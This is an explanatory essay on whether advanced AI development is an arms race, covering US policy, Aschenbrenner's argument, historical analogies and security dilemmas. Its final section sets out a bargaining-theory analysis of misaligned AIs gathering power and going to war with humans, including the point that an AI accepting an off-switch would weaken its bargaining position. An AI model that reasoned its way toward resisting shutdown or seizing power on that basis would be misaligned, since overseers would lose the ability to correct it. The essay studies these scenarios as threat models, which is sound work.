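# Arms-race and war analogies for the risks of advanced AI development

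## What is an arms race, and what does it mean to call AI development one?

People who build, govern and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its development as a race, and some call it an arms race. An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which rivals react to each other and arm faster than normal modernisation would require. In October 2026 the headline of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government's AI policy site, read: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The slogan refers to AI in general, because on 29 September President Trump had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers use "superintelligence", as one word, more narrowly to mean AI far more capable than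 the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

People who call AI development a race or an arms race may be making any of four separate claims, and they shift from one to another. The first is that many developers and governments are moving fast. The second is that moving fast is in each one's interest, given what the others are doing. The third is that there is a finish line, a moment at which somebody has won. The fourth, which the word "arms" adds, is that the prize is military dominance. None of these claims follows from the one before it. Drug companies, for example, hurry competing medicines to market every year for sound commercial reasons, but there is no point at which one company has won.

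Official American documents mix the claims in different proportions. On the policy site the prize is largely commercial: whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain "economic and security benefits". That sentence is adapted from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had "economic and military benefits" instead, according to *The AI Race Isn't Real* by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), who reject the metaphor. The White House presents the plan on *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* as a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

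The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted in January is blunter. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes of "the AI arms race", makes military dominance the goal, and tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend). Hegseth expects this race to last "for the foreseeable future", so it has no visible finish line. The Action Plan suggests one by comparing the AI race to the space race, which America won.

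### How the phrase spread

James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, traces the prominence of "arms race" to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build warships. The phrase came back with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. By then, critics of the "military industrial complex" were using it as a pejorative for mindless and dangerous waste.

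AI researchers adopted the phrase "arms race" as a warning. In 2015 a group of them signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They wrote that humanity had to choose whether to "start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and the arms they meant were actual weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), the fullest case against the phrase, opens with this letter.

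The phrase soon came to cover more than weapons. Governments began publishing national AI strategies, which invited comparisons of research, data and talent as much as of weapons. In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang said that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) notes that his evidence was Beijing's access to data and its investment in research, not weapons. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how leading AI companies and their investors later moved, over about two years, from talking about benefits for all humanity to talking about a zero-sum contest with China, in which superintelligence might be the most devastating weapon ever built.

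Early critics said the arms-race framing was harmful or inaccurate. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric was dangerous in itself because it could create the insecurity it described, make cooperation harder, and push developers to skimp on safety. Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". These objections are separate, since an accurate description can still do harm when a defence minister repeats it. Whether the arms-race description is accurate depends on what an arms race is.

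### Four tests

Political scientists have defined "arms race" in several overlapping ways. In 1958, Samuel Huntington described it as a progressive, competitive peacetime build-up of arms by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting aims or mutual fear. In 1971, Colin Gray put more weight on perception. In his definition, the parties see each other as adversaries, increase or improve their arms rapidly, and shape their forces taking into account what the other side has done and may do next.

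In 1979 Michael Wallace added numerical thresholds to the definition of an arms race, and Scharre relies on his version. It requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than domestic pressure. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, whereas growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. A state that buys new technology with a rival in mind is only modernising until its spending growth exceeds the normal range.

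An arms race is not by definition a mistake. Charles Glaser has argued that arming can be a state's rational choice even when it knows its rival will arm in response, though in other conditions restraint or arms control would serve it better. Scholars disagree about how often arms races have ended in war.

The definitions give four criteria for an arms race: identifiable rivals, weapons, mutual reaction, and abnormal growth in spending. Military AI and general-purpose AI differ in how well they meet them.

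The United States and China arguably qualify as rivals, as Scharre grants. The rivalry is less clear-cut in general-purpose AI, where Lewis counts dozens of private actors pursuing profit and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of who is ahead. The closest competitors of an American frontier developer (a builder of the most capable general-purpose models) are usually other American developers.

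Most critics begin with whether AI is a weapon. Scharre argues that it is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Competing to adopt a useful technology across an economy differs from competing to stockpile arms, but it still matters. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent, and military power shifted accordingly.

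Some military AI is weaponry. Arbel and Tokson point to the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Other military AI is office software. Hegseth's memo includes both kinds among its seven flagship projects. One project is meant to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years", and another gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The memo also requires suppliers to make their latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, so the same model can be a consumer product one month and help plan battles the next. In 2026 there is still a distinction between a weapon and a general-purpose technology, but it now applies more to how AI is used than to which product it is.

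It is easy to find countries reacting to each other over AI, but harder to tell whether their reactions amount to an arms race. Werner describes how Washington restricted exports of advanced chips, and Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, then announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own semiconductor industry in May 2024. Each side was responding to the other, but with industrial policy rather than arms. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that arms-race dynamics are already observable in military AI, as combat-tested systems spread and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange what they learn. Private investors, however, have put billions into AI because they hope for profit, and much of that money would presumably be there even if China had no AI industry. Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes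 growth of that sort.

That leaves spending, which Scharre emphasised most. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Including private investment would make the figure much larger, but most of that money doesn't buy weapons, so it is better evidence of a race than of a race in arms. Past rivals could also count battleships and missiles, whereas in AI, Lewis observes, people can pick statistics to support whatever story they want.

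The 2021 figures are now old, and newer ones look much larger. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that works on drones and other autonomous systems and had $225.9 million the year before. The request was about 240 times as much, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The total defence request, at $1.5 trillion, was 42 per cent above the current budget. That increase is nominally well above Wallace's threshold, but much of the extra money was for munitions and factories. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists more for the defence industrial base than for "next generation technology and autonomy".

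But Congress had to approve the request, and most of the drone money depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). In November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was out of time for one, and the final total now looks likely to be closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. The committee majority's bill, described in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, would provide an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group, but Congress had yet to pass it.

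Three billion dollars would still be about thirteen times what the group had this year. So spending on military autonomy, which overlaps with AI but is not the same thing, is growing abnormally fast, but from a very small base and to perhaps 0.3 per cent of the defence budget. Total American military spending, which is what Wallace measured, would hardly grow at all. The test also requires a simultaneous jump on the other side.

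*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, though it could include an arms race in military applications. Many call it a "technology race" instead. This seems right, though a military AI arms race looks closer in 2026 than it did when Scharre wrote.

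### If superintelligence would be a weapon

The 2021 verdict was qualified with "at present", and people who expect superintelligence soon have a serious reply to it. They can argue that superintelligence might work as a weapon even though today's chatbots are not weapons. Even Arbel and Tokson, who dislike nearly everything about the race metaphor, concede that a country with such a system might gain capabilities that no human opponent could conceive of or counter. If so, it makes sense to judge AI development by what the finished system could do for its owner, whatever uses the early versions are sold for. Training a frontier model would then be closer to enriching uranium than to laying power lines, and the billions in private investment would again count as arms spending.

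This answers the objection that AI is not a weapon, but it turns the claim from an observation about a visible build-up into a forecast. The forecast depends on the race having a finish line, because a capability that a rival copies within months gives nobody dominance. It also assumes that the AI's owner can control it. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would not be anyone's weapon, which is why Arbel and Tokson compare the rush to build superintelligence before anyone can align it to a race toward a brick wall.

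The forecast could matter even if it is false, though. If leaders in Beijing or Washington come to believe that the other side is close to a superweapon, they will act on that belief, and Werner worries that they might launch a pre-emptive strike.

### Security dilemmas, prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Scharre argues that military competition in AI is better described as a security dilemma, and does not conclude that it is harmless. In Robert Jervis's classic 1978 statement of the idea, the steps a state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe, and they may then respond in kind. Suppose a householder who fears burglars buys a large dog. The neighbours, who have small children, feel less safe and put up a high fence. The fence hides the householder's back gate from the street, so the householder starts to think about a second dog, although neither household wants to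 hurt the other.

Glaser noticed that Jervis's statement doesn't explain why a state should mind if its rival feels less secure, since that insecurity may deter the rival. The harm comes from how the rival responds, which can leave both sides only as secure as before but poorer, or can change warfare in a way that is worse for everyone.

With AI, one such change would be speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 how America would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Each side might automate to keep up, neither would gain an advantage, and political leaders would end up with forces that act too fast for anyone to restrain. Something similar has happened in financial markets, where high-frequency trading contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices moved sharply within moments. Regulators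 responded with automatic halts to trading, but states have no regulator above them to impose similar limits.

The other danger is a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards because each fears falling behind. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case is a good example of how haste affects testing but a weaker one of rivalry, because the programme manager said the pressure came from a funding deadline.

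Whether two sides in a security dilemma could agree to stop depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. Game theorists distinguish two situations that can look the same from outside.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Suppose two grocers on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. Each does better by opening, either to take all the trade if the other closes or to avoid losing customers if the other opens. So both open, sell in seven days what they used to sell in six, and have no day off. A law against Sunday trading would help, as would anything else that makes opening cost more than it brings in. A promise to close would not, since each would gain by breaking it.

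The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. In this game, restraint is each side's best choice if, and only if, it expects restraint from the other. For example, two friends agree not to exchange Christmas presents. Both would rather skip the shopping, but each would be embarrassed to receive a present and have none to give, so a rumour that one has been to the shops is enough to send the other out to buy something. Because neither wants to cheat, they need good information about each other rather than a law.

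What an agreement on AI would have to contain depends on whether rival governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge to slow down would achieve little without enforcement, whereas in a stag hunt, a way for each government to verify that the other is complying could be most of what the agreement needs. Which game they are in depends on how they value winning, losing and disaster. This is hard to infer from their conduct, because governments in either game may build as fast as they can for as long as they expect the other to do the same.

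## Why do some governments and companies say the race must be won?

People who say that America must win the race generally expect China to keep building advanced AI whatever America does. If they are right, American restraint would only change who builds it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team (which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people), made the fullest case for this view in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. Lawfare noted at the time that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

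The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that superintelligence will decide which countries hold economic and military power, that China can build it and will probably try, and that a dictatorship that got it first might never lose power. It also argues that only a country with a comfortable lead can risk slowing down when the technology is most dangerous. If that last claim is right, winning the race is also a way to make AI development safer.

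### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner bases his estimate of the military stakes on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of progress at the ordinary rate, so a lead of two or three years would be as large as the coalition's.

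Nuclear weapons would normally protect a country that had fallen so far behind. Aschenbrenner thinks they wouldn't in this case, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such attacks (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

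In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated China's models as equal at best to those of second-tier American labs, but he thought China could catch up once its leaders decided to. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which he considered good enough. He expected electricity to limit the largest training projects more than chips would, and in ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American labs had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that he expected Chinese spies to steal the algorithms, or even a finished model. He thought someone could explain the essentials of an algorithmic recipe in an hour's phone call.

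Past dictatorships all ended eventually, but Aschenbrenner fears that one with advanced AI might not. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots that obey one person would remove that weakness, and AI systems could assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says that he doesn't assume American values are the right ones, and that he trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes. Vice President JD Vance, in a remark that Arbel and Tokson quote, also worried that if America paused, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

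An elected president with an obedient robot army would also no longer need willing soldiers. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, but hopes America's constitutional tradition will hold. So this part of the argument supports keeping superintelligence away from the Chinese Communist Party, but it supports giving superintelligence to an American government only if someone can still check that government.

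Aschenbrenner links winning to safety because of what he expects to happen once AI systems can do AI research. Progress might then speed up dramatically, in what researchers call an "intelligence explosion". Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of it to make sure they could trust what they had built, or divert much of their computing power to safety research. With a two-year lead, they could "cash in" part of it, as he puts it, by stopping for six months, and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would leave them four months behind, and he expects that they would race on instead.

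Aschenbrenner calls the idea of agreeing with China to go slowly "fanciful". He thinks the two governments would take the danger seriously only once they understood what the technology could do, and by then they would also understand that a side that fell a few months behind might never catch up. He thinks each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize for defecting. In the 1980s, by contrast, America and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained little.

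He does want a deal with China eventually, but only after America has clearly won. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

### From argument to policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put a version of this at the top of its recommendations. The commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) urges Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as good as humans at every cognitive task. The proposed program was looser than the original Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. The government would sign multi-year contracts with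 leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, so that suppliers had to fill those orders first.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The commission's key findings give this only general support. They describe China as developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned systems, with "mixed success", and the United States as the leader in AI models. China could be doing all of that without racing towards AGI in particular.

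A year later President Trump used the same comparison for a different programme. His order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is to build a platform that uses the government's scientific data to train AI models, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal is very different from racing to build a superweapon, although Aschenbrenner expects automated research to bring about superintelligence.

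The broadest programme is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan combines lighter regulation at home with faster construction of data centres and power stations, exports of American AI to friendly countries, and tighter controls on the chips that rivals can buy. The White House recommends using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern", watching for chips that reach China through third countries, and extending controls from chipmaking machines to the parts inside them. It also suggests tariffs if allies sell China what America won't.

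Most of the plan is meant to speed up America, while the export controls are meant to slow down China. A lead depends only on the difference between the two speeds, so someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument should care about both. Companies have adopted the same reasoning. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

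Pete Hegseth's military AI strategy of January 2026 ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In the Department of War memo, he tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Hegseth said in a speech in January, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Navy has since repeated the ranking in a strategy for running AI models on warships and with Marine units, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

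There is a reasonable case for some of this, because soldiers can die when a useful tool arrives late, and an approval process designed for fighter jets is a poor fit for a program that summarises reports. Critics have also exaggerated a little. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* includes the complaint that the department measures success by the rate of adoption, "not by reliability or performance", but Hegseth ordered officials to measure the effect on missions as well as usage. However, he gave one instruction for everything from office assistants to systems that help plan attacks, and the department would find out which of them were dangerously unreliable by testing them.

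Hegseth's version of the race also differs from Aschenbrenner's in a way that matters for safety. Aschenbrenner wants America to move fast now so that it can slow down during a particular dangerous period. Hegseth's race has no end in sight, so there is no point at which the Pentagon would use its lead to slow down.

### Selling chips to China

People who want to win disagree most sharply about whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. Aschenbrenner called the export controls "a huge deal" and thought they showed great foresight. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025, saying they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but a generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government.

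Both sides can find support in the White House plan. It calls computing power essential to "novel military capabilities" and recommends denying it to adversaries. It also warns that if America fails to meet demand from allies and partners for its technology, they will turn to its rivals. People who favour sales to China apply similar reasoning there, arguing that Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers when Chinese developers rely on American chips.

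I̶n̶

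## Which wars and rivalries is AI compared with, and what did those cases show?

Officials who want a national AI programme tend to cite the Manhattan Project, while people who fear where such a programme might lead tend to cite the summer of 1914. Both groups use history to fill in what nobody yet knows about AI, such as how close the rivals are or how their leaders would behave in a crisis. Historians know a good deal about both cases, and the popular version is often wrong in ways that matter for the comparison.

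### The Manhattan Project

The US-China commission and President Trump invoked the Manhattan Project to suggest that a government can get a new technology quickly if it spends heavily and clears obstacles. The project did produce a working bomb quickly, in July 1945, about three years after the US Army took it over. It cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak.

The founders of the Manhattan Project also believed they were in a race. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb. The fear was reasonable, but the race turned out to be largely imaginary. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The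 physicists who carried on never got even a small reactor to work.

In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an intelligence unit with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its chief scientist, captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The Americans learned from them that Germany had dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb, and that the United States had kept racing against it for more than two years afterward.

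The project went on anyway, even after Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, and hardly anyone followed. He later wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

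This supports a worry, common among critics of AI racing, that a programme begun against one rival will continue for other reasons even if that rival turns out not to be in the race. It doesn't show that starting was a mistake. Nobody in Washington in 1941 could have ruled out a German bomb, and wrongly doing so could have been disastrous.

The Manhattan Project's security failures also matter for Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and then use part of it for safety work. Toby Ord, one of the scholars whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos, and argues that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader in the same way. Developers who put off safety work until just before they had a powerful system would then have very little time for it.

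Unlike Groves, who had one customer, one product, and a test that would settle whether it worked, AI companies have many customers and products and no such test. The bomb's physicists could also calculate whether their worst accident would happen. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues worked through the physics and concluded that it wouldn't. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the one new danger of an AI race, since the dangers of past arms races were that a rival would overtake you or that a war would start.

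### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Newspaper columnists published higher figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961 the agencies lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true figure seems to have been about four, and by then the United States had more.

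The analysts went wrong because they had little direct evidence of what the Soviets had built. American spy planes had photographed only part of a very large country, so finding no missiles proved little. The analysts instead estimated what Soviet factories could produce if missiles had top priority, and too readily assumed that Soviet leaders had given them that priority. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for the highest estimates. In fact, the rocket that launched Sputnik was enormous and took hours to fuel, and Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. Photographs from reconnaissance satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, eventually showed that the Soviets had few missiles. Kennedy's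 government still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones with far less computing power than observers thought those had needed. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase there. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how people in China and the United States described the release. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China ahead. DeepSeek had trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had downgraded to comply with American export rules. A House committee took this as evidence that the controls leaked, and Xinhua as evidence that they had failed. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, cheered the model but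 noticed that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

Sputnik and R1 were both real achievements, but what people inferred from them was doubtful. Anyone could download R1 and test it, so Americans knew much more about it than they had known about Soviet missiles, but they didn't know what China would build next. The intelligence agencies went wrong in 1958 by inferring what a rival would do from what it could do. A commentator who infers a Chinese plan for superintelligence from one impressive Chinese model is reasoning the same way. That inference may be right, but it needs evidence about Chinese intentions.

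The dispute over the missile gap ended once analysts could count launch sites in satellite photographs. A dispute over an AI gap may not end that way, because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside it can do.

### The summer of 1914

Henry Kissinger told *The Economist* in 2023 that America and China were in a classic pre-First World War situation. He thought the rapid progress of AI left them only five to ten years to find a way to get along. People who make this comparison usually see the First World War as one that nobody fully chose.

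After an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, and Russia mobilised to support Serbia. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France in about six weeks, before the Russian army was ready, so the plan became less likely to work each day that Russia mobilised and Germany didn't. On 29 July the Tsar cancelled an order for general mobilisation, but the next day his advisers talked him into reissuing it. On 1 August the Kaiser, wrongly believing that Britain might keep France out of the war, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

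If that is how the war began, the lesson for AI is that automated forces could leave leaders with hours or minutes to decide, where the Tsar had days. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and that such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

Historians disagree about whether railway timetables were to blame for the First World War. Moltke's claim that the trains could not go east so annoyed a general in the German army's railway section that he wrote a book after the war to disprove it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that leaders understood that mobilisation meant war and went ahead anyway. Others think Germany's leaders preferred to fight before 1917, when Russia was due to finish modernising its army and railways.

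These explanations imply different remedies. Slower weapons and better communication might prevent an accidental war, but they would do much less to prevent one that a government starts deliberately because it expects to be weaker later. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies the second explanation to superintelligence. As one state gets close to building it, others may attack because they can't trust any promise that state makes about how it will behave afterwards.

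Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America going to war over the other's AI while it looks harmless, because both have nuclear weapons and governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In 1914, by contrast, general staffs could expect their countries to survive a war even if they lost it. However, America did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be more likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

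A war between AI rivals could also start over something other than AI. Kempkey and colleagues point out that smaller conflicts that drew in major powers preceded or accompanied the most destructive wars of the twentieth century. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious candidate to draw in AI rivals, as the dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in the other major powers in 1914.

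### Mobilising for safety

People who want more work on AI safety also use wartime comparisons. In 2023 the policy analyst Samuel Hammond called for "a Manhattan project for AI safety". A broader version of the idea takes as its model the whole American economy of the Second World War, which shifted quickly to military production. In May 1940, when American factories were making a few thousand military planes a year, Roosevelt asked for 50,000 a year. In 1944 they made about 96,000. Carmakers stopped building cars for civilians in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines and bombers. At its peak the war took more than a third of national output.

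Those factories mostly made more of things that engineers already knew how to design. A government could pay for ten times as many alignment researchers and ten times as much computing power, which might well help. But it couldn't write the researchers a specification, because nobody yet knows what a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence would look like.

Wartime mobilisation also depended on an enemy. Americans accepted petrol rationing and government direction of industry after Pearl Harbor, and were eager to end both after the war. The danger that worries safety researchers comes from systems that American companies are building, which makes it hard to rally the public against. China is a much more familiar enemy, so a politician who asks for wartime powers over AI may find it easiest to use them to speed up development. The US-China commission's plan for reaching AGI, for example,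 includes a "DX" rating, which descends from the ratings that directed wartime production.

### AI as the enemy

In all of these comparisons the enemy is another country. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers a war against AI itself in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He imagines AI systems that are about as capable as people, have goals that conflict with ours, and could gather enough power to rival a state. Those conflicting goals wouldn't necessarily lead to war. Most conflicts don't, because war destroys things that both sides want. Goldstein explains the exceptions with the bargaining model of war that James Fearon set out in 1995.

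Suppose humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. If humans win with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AIs, for a total of 1 − *d*. A settlement destroys nothing, so the two sides have an extra *d* to share. With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

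That reasoning fails if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely, because scores on AI benchmarks don't translate into odds of victory, there is no earlier war to learn from, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile tools, and so put the human chance of winning at 100 per cent. In this example, that would rule out a deal with any AI that rated its own chances above 25 per cent.

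Humans and AIs may fight even if they agree about the odds, because the odds are about to change. Suppose resources worth 1 are at stake this year and again next year, and a war this year would destroy a fifth of them in both years and give the winner the rest. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but will have only 10 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44, to them. To keep the peace, the AIs could let humans have everything this year, which is worth 1. But next year the AIs would expect 0.72 from war and would accept no less, so humans would get at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, and they do better by attacking now. The AIs could promise to give humans more next year, but nobody could enforce the promise.

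If the shift were smaller, and the human chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to humans and a deal would be possible. Goldstein thinks large, sudden shifts are likely with AI, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers add data and computing power, and because AI may do more of the work of improving AI. Some natural compromises would themselves cause a shift. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who let an AI improve itself.

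Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Enemies often observe limits they never negotiated, settling on lines that both can see, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side keeps to them as long as it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt game. But AIs might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities.

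Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, trading with AIs that hold property and contract rights, and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Property and territory would also give AIs more power, which could cause the kind of shift he fears. A cap on capabilities would require human developers to agree despite the competition between companies and between states.

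When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, one reader objected that there would be no single human side and no single AI side. He replied that one AI, or several acting together, would only need enough power to compete with human states. Another reader compared an AI disaster to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. If advanced AI is like that, Goldstein's theory would not apply. However, the theory might not require actual negotiation. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory without assuming any talks, on the grounds that humans can affect an AI through the labour and chips they supply and the losses they can inflict.

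Goldstein assumes that "human level" covers a wide range of AI capabilities, but a third reader doubted this. Goldstein grants that his model doesn't apply to systems dramatically stronger than humans, which would no more need to bargain with us than we need to bargain with ants. If AI passes through the human range in a year or two, the model will apply for only that long.

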